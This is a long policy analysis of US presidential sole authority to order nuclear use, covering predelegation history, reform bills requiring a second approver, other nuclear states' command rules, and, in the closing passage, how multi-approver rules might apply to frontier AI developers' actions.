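Orders code-named "Furtherance" left even less to human judgment. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, they called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was not nuclear and only one of those countries was responsible. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing the orders. Johnson revised them to require that commanders answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only, and to allow a limited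 response against the country responsible.

Later presidents withdrew the remaining permissions. The last known formal delegation allowed the head of NORAD to use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend the United States and Canada, under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to contact civilian leaders. It appears to have ended in 1992. The Pentagon did not finish fitting submarine missiles with a coded control device until 1997, and before then some crews could physically have launched without contact with the national command. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognized that the risks of predelegation "outweighed the benefits". Better warning systems and airborne command posts had also made predelegation less necessary.

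The government did not officially confirm the early delegations until 1998, so the public might not know about a current one. Singh (2018) wrote in *Unchecked and Unbalanced* that the extent of predelegation was still unclear. Ellsberg thought the secrecy was self-defeating because predelegation can deter an enemy from attacking the president only if the enemy knows about it.

### The case for sole authority

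Speed is mainly a reason for letting the president retaliate alone. It is a weaker reason for letting him order first use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons before the other side has used them. In discussing restrictions on first use, Singh is more concerned about who has legitimate authority, and about what a deadlock would do to the credibility of American threats, than about the time approval takes.

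American governments have refused to rule out first use because they want the possibility to deter attacks, including conventional ones, on the United States and its allies. An enemy that expected Congress to refuse or argue for weeks might take greater risks. Singh thinks extreme partisan division makes this problem worse. He adds that new kinds of limited war are becoming possible, in which a president might face a nuclear decision during a conventional fight.

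Singh also doubts that the Constitution allows Congress to tell the president how to use weapons the country already has, although Congress may refuse to buy a weapon. The earlier Articles of Confederation gave Congress the power to direct military operations, and the framers left that power out of the Constitution. Other scholars reply that Congress's authority to make rules for the armed forces covers nuclear weapons. A Congressional Research Service memorandum that Singh quotes found "no clear answer" on whether such a law would be constitutional.

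Defenders of sole authority also value having a single, elected decision-maker. Knight-Boyle considers it undemocratic to give an unelected official, such as the defense secretary or the head of Strategic Command, a veto over the president. A second approver might also be dead or unreachable, which could leave the United States unable to respond to an attack.

Supporters can also point to how presidents have behaved. *A Sobering Duty*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS of each president's experience with nuclear command, found that presidents were generally horrified by the war plans they inherited. Many made nuclear threats, but they tried to avoid using the weapons. They consulted their advisers and did not always follow the advice.

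This history is a good reason to let the president veto a launch but a weaker reason to let him order one alone, because a second approver with only a veto could not have forced a reluctant president to attack. The absence of nuclear use since 1945 also does not rule out a substantial annual risk. If the chance of use had been 3.6% every year, there would still have been a one-in-20 chance of no use in 81 years.

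Knight-Boyle finds serious problems with every alternative and concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist. She sees this as an argument for eliminating the weapons. Singh opposes a role for Congress but would require another executive branch official to agree.

### The case against

One objection is that the president may have to act on a false warning. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics cite several Cold War false alarms and argue that a president who had responded within the 30-minute deadline would have started a global nuclear war. Defenders reply that the president can always wait and would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack.

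In January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii pressed the wrong button and sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming missile. The worker's agency took 38 minutes to text a correction. The military's sensors had detected nothing, so this alarm would not have set off the launch procedure. A similar mistake during a crisis with a nuclear power would be harder to dismiss, because officials might suspect that a cyberattack had disabled the sensors. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear strategy official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a warning can inspire very high confidence but that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

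A second approver would offer little protection against a false warning, because they would have the same data and the same deadline as the president. The risk of a false warning is therefore mainly a reason to give the president more time. It would justify adding an approver only if that person were more willing to wait.

Impairment is a stronger reason for a second approver, since two people are less likely to be drunk, ill or enraged at the same time. Knight-Boyle notes that Kennedy took strong pain medication, that Richard Nixon drank heavily before he resigned, and that Reagan received an Alzheimer's diagnosis five years after leaving office. She doesn't claim that any of this affected a nuclear decision. The military certifies the people who handle warheads but not the president, who needs only to win an election. The Constitution lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet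 take power from an unfit president, but they would have to do it before he gave the order.

Losing the identification codes could also delay a president's response to a real attack. Clinton reportedly lost his for months. After a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his code card, and the FBI recovered it from a trash can.

Critics also doubt that the law would stop a reckless order. Under the laws of armed conflict, an attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military and civilian targets, and not cause civilian harm disproportionate to its military purpose. No court applies these tests before a launch, so the order only has to satisfy the officers who receive it. Most of them are not lawyers, although military lawyers would probably advise them. Reviewing the prepared strike options in advance helps only partly, because whether a strike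 is necessary depends on the circumstances at the time.

The tests can also permit enormous destruction. For example, Weaver considers a strike that would kill seven million Russian civilians proportionate if planners can show that it would save 170 million Americans. He is not very worried about a president who suddenly goes mad in peacetime. He sees much less protection against one who is "erratic in a war", when the commander in chief has wide discretion and can more easily find a legal justification.

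### Whether anyone would stop the president

Military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Refusing a lawful order is punishable by up to five years' confinement in peacetime and by death in wartime. Missile crews can hardly judge whether a launch order is lawful, because the message they receive contains a plan number and a launch time but no reason for the attack. Any refusal would have to come from the senior officers at the command center or the head of Strategic Command.

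Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called him unprompted, he would have asked his own operations center why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He would then have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If they were not, he would have paused to discuss the matter with the president. In Kehler's view, an officer who receives such a call should "not say 'no'" but should say that the military needs more information. If the order proved illegal, the officers would have to refuse it.

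This gives commanders a way to delay an order, which could help a great deal because the president might calm down and more advisers would have a chance to object. Kehler could not imagine officers replying "You got it, boss", though he accepted that it was theoretically possible. He commanded the forces and knows the procedure, but no commander is publicly known to have faced the situation he described. A determined president could also dismiss an officer who stalled. Singh notes that nobody has settled how the duty to refuse an illegal order fits with the president's power to fire people.

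Kehler's questions also protect less once a crisis is under way. He said commanders would look for an "entering argument", a clear reason to be discussing nuclear weapons. A confrontation with a nuclear power would provide one, and so might a regional war that escalated unexpectedly. Weaver's erratic wartime president would therefore pass Kehler's first test more easily than a president who called when there was no crisis.

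Senior officials have twice tried to add a check of their own. In 1974, as Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was so alarmed by his behaviour that he told military officials to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. This in effect created a two-person rule without the president's agreement. An officer who received an order from Nixon would have had to choose between obeying it and waiting for Schlesinger, who had no legal power to block it. In a real attack, the United States could have lost its chance to retaliate during the wait.

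General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did something similar near the end of Donald Trump's first term. After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Milley told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if they received a launch order from the president. He had also phoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack.

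In a memorandum to Congress that September, Milley wrote that he belonged to the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the "chain of command". According to the Congressional Research Service, he said the chairman would join the decision conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed. If that was all he meant in January, he was reminding officers of the normal procedure. But officers who believed they needed his permission might have delayed a lawful order.

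These episodes show that officials close to two presidents thought the existing rule was not safe enough. They do not show that an informal check would work, because neither president is known to have ordered a launch. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman warned in 2017 that counting on the military to disobey without clear legal backing was unreliable and constitutionally dangerous. It would also reverse Truman's purpose in taking the decision away from generals.

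The conference and its questions also depend heavily on custom. Knight-Boyle asks whether an administration that disregarded other norms could dismantle these customs too. She cites the Trump administration's domestic military deployments and dismissals of officials in 2025, but adds that none of these actions is known to have affected the launch system.

### The dispute during the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 7 April, Trump wrote online that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both worked on national security under Clinton, argued in the Los Angeles Times in June that the risk of a president ordering a nuclear attack had never been greater. They pointed to Trump's threats, his impulsive late-night posts and his decision to attack Iran without Congress. They wrote that many officials had helped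 plan the conventional attack, but that a nuclear order could take minutes and involve only the president.

Other critics focused on Trump's psychology. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argued that he had many characteristics that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. The Common Dreams opinion article *We Should All Be Worried* cited his 2018 boast that his gut sometimes told him more than anybody's brain could. A medical analyst said in April that Trump was showing all the signs of dementia, but PolitiFact noted that he had no public diagnosis. His threats and how he makes decisions are better evidence, because anyone can examine them.

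Defenders of the system can answer that a threat is not an order, and that many earlier presidents made nuclear threats while trying to avoid using nuclear weapons. A threat may also be meant to win concessions, though Andreasen and Lake reject that excuse. On 15 October, Trump told the television channel Newsmax, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to." Gary Samore, a politics professor at Brandeis University, called an American nuclear strike on Iran "extremely unlikely", according to IBTimes UK's *White House Won't Rule Out Any Option*. A rule written with one president in mind would also bind his successors, who might face a very different emergency.

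Meanwhile, the Pentagon was increasing the president's nuclear options for deterring or responding to a "nuclear contingency", according to testimony by its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, quoted in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). Colby had told a conference in August that he wanted the options to be "credible, rational". Supporters of limited options believe an enemy may doubt a threat of all-out war but take a smaller threat seriously.

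In November, the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged the Pentagon to drop the plans. In a letter reported in Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, they argued that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more usable and that this makes a catastrophic war more likely. The disagreement matters for sole authority because a small strike is easier to defend as proportionate, so officers who would balk at destroying a city might find it harder to call the use of a single low-yield weapon illegal.

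Rumours made it harder to judge how close the danger was. In April, the retired CIA analyst Larry Johnson said on a podcast that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes at a White House meeting. The White House called the story false, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is General Dan Caine*. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found no credible report of the incident, and Johnson later wrote that he had no confirmation, so the story is not evidence that informal checks work.

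In early November, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson claimed that Trump might be days away from a nuclear strike on Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex in Iran. He argued that no conventional bomb could reach the tunnels and said Trump might decide by 7 November. Carlson offered no evidence, and that date passed without a nuclear strike. A White House official had declined to discuss military plans and said Trump was keeping all options open to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. By 4 November the White House was challenging the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Tucker Carlson Says Netanyahu Is Pushing Trump to Nuke Iran* (2026). Outsiders could not check either account because any such planning would be secret.

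The war also tested how far Congress could restrain a president who was already fighting. In June, both houses passed a resolution directing Trump to end the war unless Congress authorized it. The White House said the resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), and the fighting went on. The resolution did not have the force of law, so ignoring it was not the same as breaking a statute. A binding law on first use would put more pressure on the president and give officers firmer grounds to refuse an order.

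The Republicans lost heavily in the congressional elections on 3 November, largely because voters were frustrated with the war. This gives some support to the argument that elected leaders answer to the public. But the vote came eight months after the war began, and Trump remained commander in chief. On 19 November, the Senate rejected another resolution by 51 to 48, according to Reuters' *US Senate Republicans reject bid to limit Trump's war powers on Iran* (2026).

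Democrats will control both houses from 3 January 2027 and say ending the war in Iran will be a priority. Senator Tim Kaine, who has led several of the attempts to stop it, said Congress "can't make a president follow the law if he's going to violate the law". He suggested using the government's funding bill instead (Murray, *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*). Cutting off money might stop a war that costs billions of dollars a month, but it could not stop a nuclear strike that the president orders with existing weapons.

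## Requiring a second approval for nuclear use: proposals and other countries' practice

Some members of Congress have tried since at least 1972 to stop presidents from ordering a nuclear first strike alone. That year the Senate voted 68 to 10 against an amendment by William Fulbright that would have required a declaration of war or Congress's prior approval, according to Singh. A similar bill in 2017 had 81 co-sponsors in the House, all but one of them Democrats, but never came to a vote. The current proposals would also restrict first use but are meant to leave the president free to retaliate.

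### Four ways to involve somebody else

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* in the Senate (S. 192) and House (H.R. 669). The bills would bar federal spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike in the declaration. Congress last declared war in 1942, and presidents have fought many wars since then without a declaration, so in practice the bills would come close to banning first use.

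Representative Scott Peters's *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (H.R. 3564) would require much less. The defense secretary would have to certify to five congressional leaders, within the seven days before a first strike, that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The leaders could not block the strike.

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that two officials certify a president's order to use nuclear weapons. The defense secretary would certify that the order was valid, meaning that it came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Singh supports this plan but notes that both officials might certify an order they thought unwise. The defense secretary, like a missile crew, would check only that the order was genuine.

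In the Los Angeles Times, Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake called for a law requiring the president at least to consult congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first. The leaders could not veto the decision, but the president would have to hear from people he had not appointed. Andreasen and Lake see this as protection against a president who consults only "yes" men and women.

| Proposal | What the president would need | When he would not need it | How it would take effect |
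|---|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu | A declaration of war that expressly authorizes the strike | After the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs confirm a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally | Ban on spending |
| Peters | The defense secretary's certificate that the decision is valid and legal | In a declared war, in response to a nuclear attack, or on warning of an incoming missile | Ban on spending |
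| Betts and Waxman | Certificates from the defense secretary (validity) and the attorney general (legality) | "Under conditions of enemy attack" | Law or executive order |
| Andreasen and Lake | Consultation with congressional leaders | Possible exceptions for a declared war or a truly imminent nuclear attack | Law |

A spending ban would restrict the use of weapons the government already owns by making an unapproved order illegal, which would give officers a clear reason to refuse it. But probably only senior officers at the command center would know whether the president had obtained the declaration or certificate. Neither bill would change the launch codes or create a new penalty. A physical lock would be a stronger safeguard. For example, the defense secretary could hold a code that the command center would need to send a valid first-use order. Retaliation would then need a separate route,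 and somebody would have to prevent a president from using that route for a first strike.

Another approach is to regulate how the president reaches a decision. Rudesill, in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, proposes a law for cases in which no nuclear attack is imminent, under which officials would use the available time to compare nuclear and other options, preferably through the National Security Council. He argues that a nuclear decision today would probably be more like the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden than the surprise attack for which the launch system was designed. Congress already sets rules for how presidents approve covert operations. Rudesill wants a statute because a president can waive his own rules. He accepts that the law might not stop a determined rogue president, but it would give officers new grounds to resist.

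None of the bills is close to becoming law. According to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, H.R. 669 was still in committee in July 2026 (*Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*) and H.R. 3564 was still in committee in June (*The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*). S. 192 went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in January 2025. As of December 2026, none of the three is known to have advanced since. They will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Democrats' new majorities could make a vote more likely, but a president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The Betts–Waxman and Andreasen–Lake plans are published proposals, not bills.

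### Giving the president more time

William Perry and Tom Collina would leave the decision with the president but remove the pressure to make it in minutes. They recommend taking land-based missiles off high alert and giving up the option to launch them on warning of an attack. In a book quoted by Knight-Boyle, they argue that deterrence does not require an immediate response, since the threat of a later one would also discourage an attack.

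Requiring the president to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating would address false warnings better than a second approver could, because the president could not start a war in response to a faulty radar reading. It would do little to stop an unprovoked first strike, though, because the president could still order one from submarines or bombers.

Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, raises two objections to taking the missiles off alert. First, the Minuteman guidance system was designed to run continuously and often fails to restart after maintenance, so nobody knows how many missiles would return to alert or how quickly. Second, if Russia and the United States had both taken their missiles off alert, each might race to restore them in a crisis, and whichever side finished first would have a reason to strike before the other was ready.

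Weaver would instead put bombers on alert and send more submarines to sea when a crisis begins. More weapons could then survive an attack, so the president would lose less by waiting. Knight-Boyle points out that an enemy might see these preparations as the start of an attack. Peter Feaver suggests using missile defenses to buy time, but Russia and China could build more missiles to overwhelm them.

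The president can already choose to wait before retaliating. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could survive a first attack and did not have to rely on launching during it. She also describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president would order the military to retaliate at a set hour and could cancel the order if the warning proved false. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt this because of worries about deterrence and reassuring allies.

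### Whether Congress can limit first use

Opponents of these bills argue that the Constitution gives command of military operations to the president alone. Supporters can cite a 1952 Supreme Court case in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against a law that Congress has passed. But Singh warns that federal courts have often refused to settle disputes over war powers. An officer who received a launch order could not count on a judge to decide whether the president or Congress was right.

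Singh also argues that a ban on first use would conflict with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which he reads as letting presidents start hostilities with any weapon and continue them for up to 90 days. This objection is weak because the resolution, by its own terms, gives the president no authority he would otherwise lack, and because Congress can replace an old law with a new one.

A certificate is easier to defend constitutionally than a congressional veto. Singh says the two officials in the Betts–Waxman plan would not share the president's decision, because they would only confirm who had given the order and whether it was lawful. However, if they may not judge the order's merits, they cannot refuse one that is legal but reckless. A president could avoid the constitutional dispute by adopting the plan through an executive order, but he or a successor could revoke it just as easily.

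Congress's June vote against the war with Iran lacked the force of law and relied on a disputed part of the 1973 resolution. Under that part, the president must withdraw forces if both houses direct him to, but administrations of both parties have called the procedure unconstitutional, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who had backed an earlier measure, voted against the November one partly because it would not go to the president and was "just a statement from Congress". The nuclear bills, by contrast, would become statutes if they passed.

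Requiring Congress to authorize each first strike might also weaken American threats. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones, though American leaders had privately ruled this out. Had the Markey–Lieu bills been law, Iraq would have known that the threat was empty unless Congress had openly authorized a nuclear strike. Analysts disagree about whether the warning deterred Iraq, so it is unclear how much the United States would lose by giving up such threats.

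Congress might also refuse for the wrong reasons or consent too easily. Because the House and Senate must both approve, they form a 2-of-2 rule, and Singh fears a deadlock in which only one authorizes a strike. He also cites an experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which most Americans were willing to support a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians in an Iranian city to avoid heavy American losses in a ground war. In a separate poll cited by Knight-Boyle, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Many people may therefore want Congress to vote on nuclear use but still be willing to see it approve a strike.

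### Choosing a second approver who can refuse

Knight-Boyle objects to giving an unelected official a veto and also argues that defense secretaries are unlikely to stand up to the president who chose them. Both criticisms could be right, because a secretary could obstruct one president and obey the next. Singh replies that senators should examine nominees more carefully, which helps only if the Senate is willing to reject the president's choices.

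The president could also dismiss an official who refused to approve a strike. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson and his deputy refused and resigned, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Singh expects that the threat of a similar crisis would deter a president from forcing through a nuclear strike, and he considers such a crisis "infinitely preferable" to a nuclear massacre.

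That is a reasonable hope, but Nixon did get what he wanted that evening. If a president can keep replacing approvers, a rule that appears to require one particular official's consent can be satisfied by any one of several officials. If each had an independent 10% chance of approving a harmful order, a president who could try three of them would have a 27.1% chance of getting approval. A law could prevent this by making a refusal last for 48 hours, even if someone else takes over the office.

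The vice president would avoid two of these problems, because voters elect the vice president and the president cannot dismiss him or her. But the two belong to the same administration and usually the same party, so they may misjudge a crisis in the same way. A congressional leader from the other party would be more independent. Some reformers in the 1980s wanted a committee of senior members of Congress to decide, but Singh says the president cannot constitutionally delegate his command to them.

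A second approver could be dead or out of reach when needed. Peters (2026) responds to this risk in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, saying that the defense secretary "will almost certainly be reachable during a crisis". This is plausible for a planned first strike, which allows time to find people, but less convincing if the enemy is attacking American command centers in a conventional war.

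A 2-of-3 rule could help, but if the president were one of the three, the other two could order a nuclear strike against his wishes. A safer rule would require the president and any two of three other approvers. If each approver consents to 10% of harmful orders and 90% of good ones, as assumed earlier, this rule would allow 2.8% of a president's harmful orders and 97.2% of the good ones. If each approver could be reached 90% of the time, at least two would be available 97.2% of the time.

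Requiring approval from the president and either of two other people would be faster, and at least one of those two would be available 99% of the time. But 19% of harmful orders would pass, because the president would need to persuade only one of them. Three cabinet members who owed their jobs to the president and had heard the same briefing would provide much less protection than calculated here.

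### Deciding whether an attack has begun

Limiting the rule to first use removes most objections about speed. But someone must then decide whether the United States is under attack, and that decision determines whether the president needs consent.

Under S. 192, a nuclear strike counts as first use, and needs a declaration of war, unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike has already taken place. The bill has no exception for launching on a warning, so the president would apparently have to wait for an explosion. It also gives the two officials a role in retaliation. If an attack killed them before they could confirm it, the president's response would count as first use unless their replacements could confirm the attack.

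Peters's bill avoids this by exempting any response to a nuclear attack, whether or not the officials have confirmed it. It also exempts a "launch-on-warning scenario", in which American sensors have detected a missile that would land on the United States or an ally. The bill defines allies as NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. It does not require the missile to be nuclear or the attack to be large. A single conventional missile heading for Turkey, a NATO member, would seem to allow the president to launch nuclear weapons without the certificate.

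Betts and Waxman's phrase "conditions of enemy attack" is even more open to dispute, since it might cover a cyberattack on warning satellites or the shelling of an American base. Knight-Boyle warns that arguing about whether the rule applied could delay officials and confuse the chain of command. Hypersonic weapons would make the question harder because they can change course after launch, so officers might not know where they would land.

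It would help to narrow the exception so that the president could act alone only after a nuclear explosion, or when two different kinds of sensor had detected an attack large enough to threaten the country's ability to retaliate. The president would still decide alone in the situation where a false warning is most dangerous. Peters accepts that his exception is open to criticism from both sides and describes it as a trade-off between speed and restraint. Perry and Collina's proposal would do more to remove the danger of launching on a false warning, because it would end the option to launch on warning and therefore the need for an exception.

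### Who decides in other nuclear-armed countries

Singh places Britain, France and North Korea with the United States among the highly centralized countries. He considers decision-making more collective in China, India, Israel and Pakistan, and puts Russia in between. The Nautilus Institute argues that practically every nuclear-armed state leaves the decision to one leader. Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between a country's formal rules and what outsiders think would happen.

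| Country | Formal rule | What outsiders do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president decides | Whether the defense minister or the chief of the General Staff must also take part |
| China | The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces under Communist Party leadership | Whether Xi Jinping needs anybody's agreement |
| India | A political council chaired by the prime minister authorizes use | How the council votes |
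| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, controls the weapons | Whether civilians could overrule the army |
| France | The president gives the order | What senior officers would do if they thought it unlawful |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister authorizes use | Whether the head of the armed forces could refuse to pass on the order |

Russia's president, defense minister and chief of the General Staff each reportedly have a briefcase, known as the Cheget, that connects them to the nuclear command system. Some analysts infer that at least two of the three officials must act to send an order. The other two briefcases might instead be backups in case the president is dead.

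The difference mattered in August 1991, when plotters trying to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cut off his communications at his holiday home in Crimea. One of the plotters, the defense minister, had another briefcase. He could have ordered a launch if any one briefcase was enough, but if Gorbachev's was essential, the Soviet Union may have been unable to order one.

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Xi Jinping chairs its Central Military Commission and has final responsibility for the commission's work, even though it looks like a group of approvers. By the end of January 2026, expulsions and investigations had left only Xi and one other of the seven members who took their seats in 2022. China traditionally stored most warheads apart from their missiles, so a launch required many people to cooperate. American officials believe that it now keeps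 some of its forces more ready to fire.

Under rules India's government published in 2003, only the Political Council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorize nuclear use. An Executive Council led by the national security adviser advises it and carries out its decisions. The Political Council's voting rule is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other ministers have a veto or only advise the prime minister. The government has also approved backup chains of command for retaliation but has kept the details secret. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, although it reserves the right to answer a major biological or chemical attack with them.

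Pakistan has made no such promise, so its command rules matter for first use as well as retaliation. Its National Command Authority includes both ministers and military chiefs, and outside analysts generally believe the army has the most influence. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 increased that influence. It abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and made the army chief, Asim Munir, also the head of all the armed forces. It also created a commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on Munir's recommendation.

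The amendment did not formally give Munir sole authority over nuclear weapons. But a committee such as Pakistan's National Command Authority, however many seats it has, is less independent and offers less protection when several of the people involved owe their positions to one officer.

France and Britain are more open about who decides. French regulations give the president the authority to order nuclear use and make the chief of the defense staff responsible for carrying out the order. President Emmanuel Macron has offered to discuss how French weapons might help protect other European countries, but has said the decision to use them would remain with the French president. In Britain, the chief of the defence staff passes the prime minister's order to the submarine force. Some commentators think the chief could refuse an unlawful or irrational order, but the government has published no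 procedure for refusing one.

### When the decision-maker is dead

Britain prepares for the prime minister's death with the letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes the same instructions by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. The letters stay sealed in safes on board. A commander may open one only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and killed the prime minister and any deputy named to decide instead. Commanders reportedly check, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

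The instructions are secret, and officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office. According to former officials and historians, a prime minister may order the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgment or to put the submarine under an ally's command. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later said he would have used the weapons if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself.

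This is a form of predelegation, but Eisenhower gave American commanders permission to attack, whereas a British commander may open the safe and find an order not to. An enemy cannot know what the order says, so even a prime minister who would never retaliate leaves some deterrent in place. The main weakness is that a submerged crew must decide whether the government still exists. The crew might mistake a broken receiver for a sign of the country's destruction, so the commander needs several independent signs. The prime minister must also choose without knowing who will have attacked or why.

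The Soviet Union developed a more elaborate answer called Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", which entered service in 1985. Former Soviet officers described it to Western researchers after the Cold War. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the General Staff, a small group of officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch. They would fire rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

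On this account, Perimeter could not start a war by itself. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the final step. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear communications, argued that Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who knew that the country could retaliate after his death would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. But this benefit depends on the sensors and the officers in the bunker not being wrong at the same time. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter enemies who did not know it existed.

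The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. Outsiders do not know how it works today or whether people still make the final decision. North Korea has gone further in its published rules, with a 2022 law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

### Consent between allies

The oldest rule requiring a second approval for nuclear use was the Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in August 1943. It gave Britain and the United States a veto over each other's use of atomic weapons. Britain consented to their use against Japan on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test of a bomb. Although Britain had a formal veto, it was approving a plan that the United States had already made.

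Few members of Congress knew about the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Senators who later learned that a foreign government had a veto over American weapons were furious, and Britain formally gave up the consent clause in January 1948 as part of a new arrangement for sharing information and uranium.

Britain later regained a more limited veto because American bombers used British airfields. In the early 1950s, the two governments agreed that they would decide jointly on using these bases in an emergency. In June 1958, Robert Murphy of the State Department and Patrick Dean of the Foreign Office set out how this would work for nuclear attacks. Under the Murphy–Dean agreement, which remained secret for decades, the president and the prime minister would decide by speaking to each other directly.

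The agreement covered nuclear forces in Britain, including the Thor missiles, which had British and American keys. It gave Britain no say over bombers taking off from Nebraska or submarines in the open ocean. A president without Britain's consent could therefore use weapons based elsewhere, and the British veto mattered less as the United States acquired more of those weapons. The promised joint decision also required enough time for a telephone call.

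NATO has a similar arrangement for the American bombs in Europe. Under its published procedure, a nuclear mission needs political approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. An allied government could also refuse to let its aircraft carry the bombs. But these requirements apply only to NATO missions and do not stop the president from using American weapons on his own.

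### The submarine B-59

The best-known story of one person vetoing a nuclear attack comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear-armed torpedo. Its batteries were running down, the heat inside was extreme, and its officers could not reach Moscow. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before they could fire the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov was the only one to refuse.

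The main source for this story is Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's published account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. The account does not describe a vote or a veto.

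Arkhipov gave a different account in 1997. He said the danger was greatest after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, blinded the officers with searchlights and fired close by. He thought the captain could have mistaken this for an attack and dived, after which nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them. The two men may have been describing different moments on the same day, and both were speaking decades later.

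Historians also disagree about how close B-59 came to firing and who was allowed to give the order. Some officers from the four Soviet submarines on the mission said that only Moscow could authorize the use of a nuclear torpedo. Another remembered a senior officer telling them before they sailed that they could use one if the Americans blew a hole in the hull. No published Soviet order shows that three officers had to consent.

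The testimony supports giving Arkhipov some credit, because Savitsky consulted him before deciding to surface. Arkhipov was the submarine brigade's chief of staff and was aboard B-59 for that voyage. He held the same rank as Savitsky and, unlike the submarine's other officers, did not serve under him, which probably made it easier for him to disagree.

If the popular version were true, Arkhipov's refusal would have stopped the attack only because all three officers had to agree. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the other two could have fired the torpedo without him.

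## Deciding which AI actions need several approvers, and who approves them today

A missile crew's rules govern one action, the launch. A frontier AI developer takes several kinds of action that could do great harm, and a rule that suits one may be wrong for another. A training run lasts for weeks, so approvers have time to think and can change their minds partway. A company can also withdraw a model that customers use through its servers, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been stolen or published.

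A designer should therefore consider six actions separately: copying model weights, starting or enlarging a training run, deploying a model internally, releasing it externally, changing the instructions or safeguards of a live model, and pausing or restarting work.

Developers mostly write their own rules for these actions, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. METR, an organization that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include conditions for halting development or deployment. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers and concluded that vague commitments made it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its promises. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would still score only 54%, three times the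 median.

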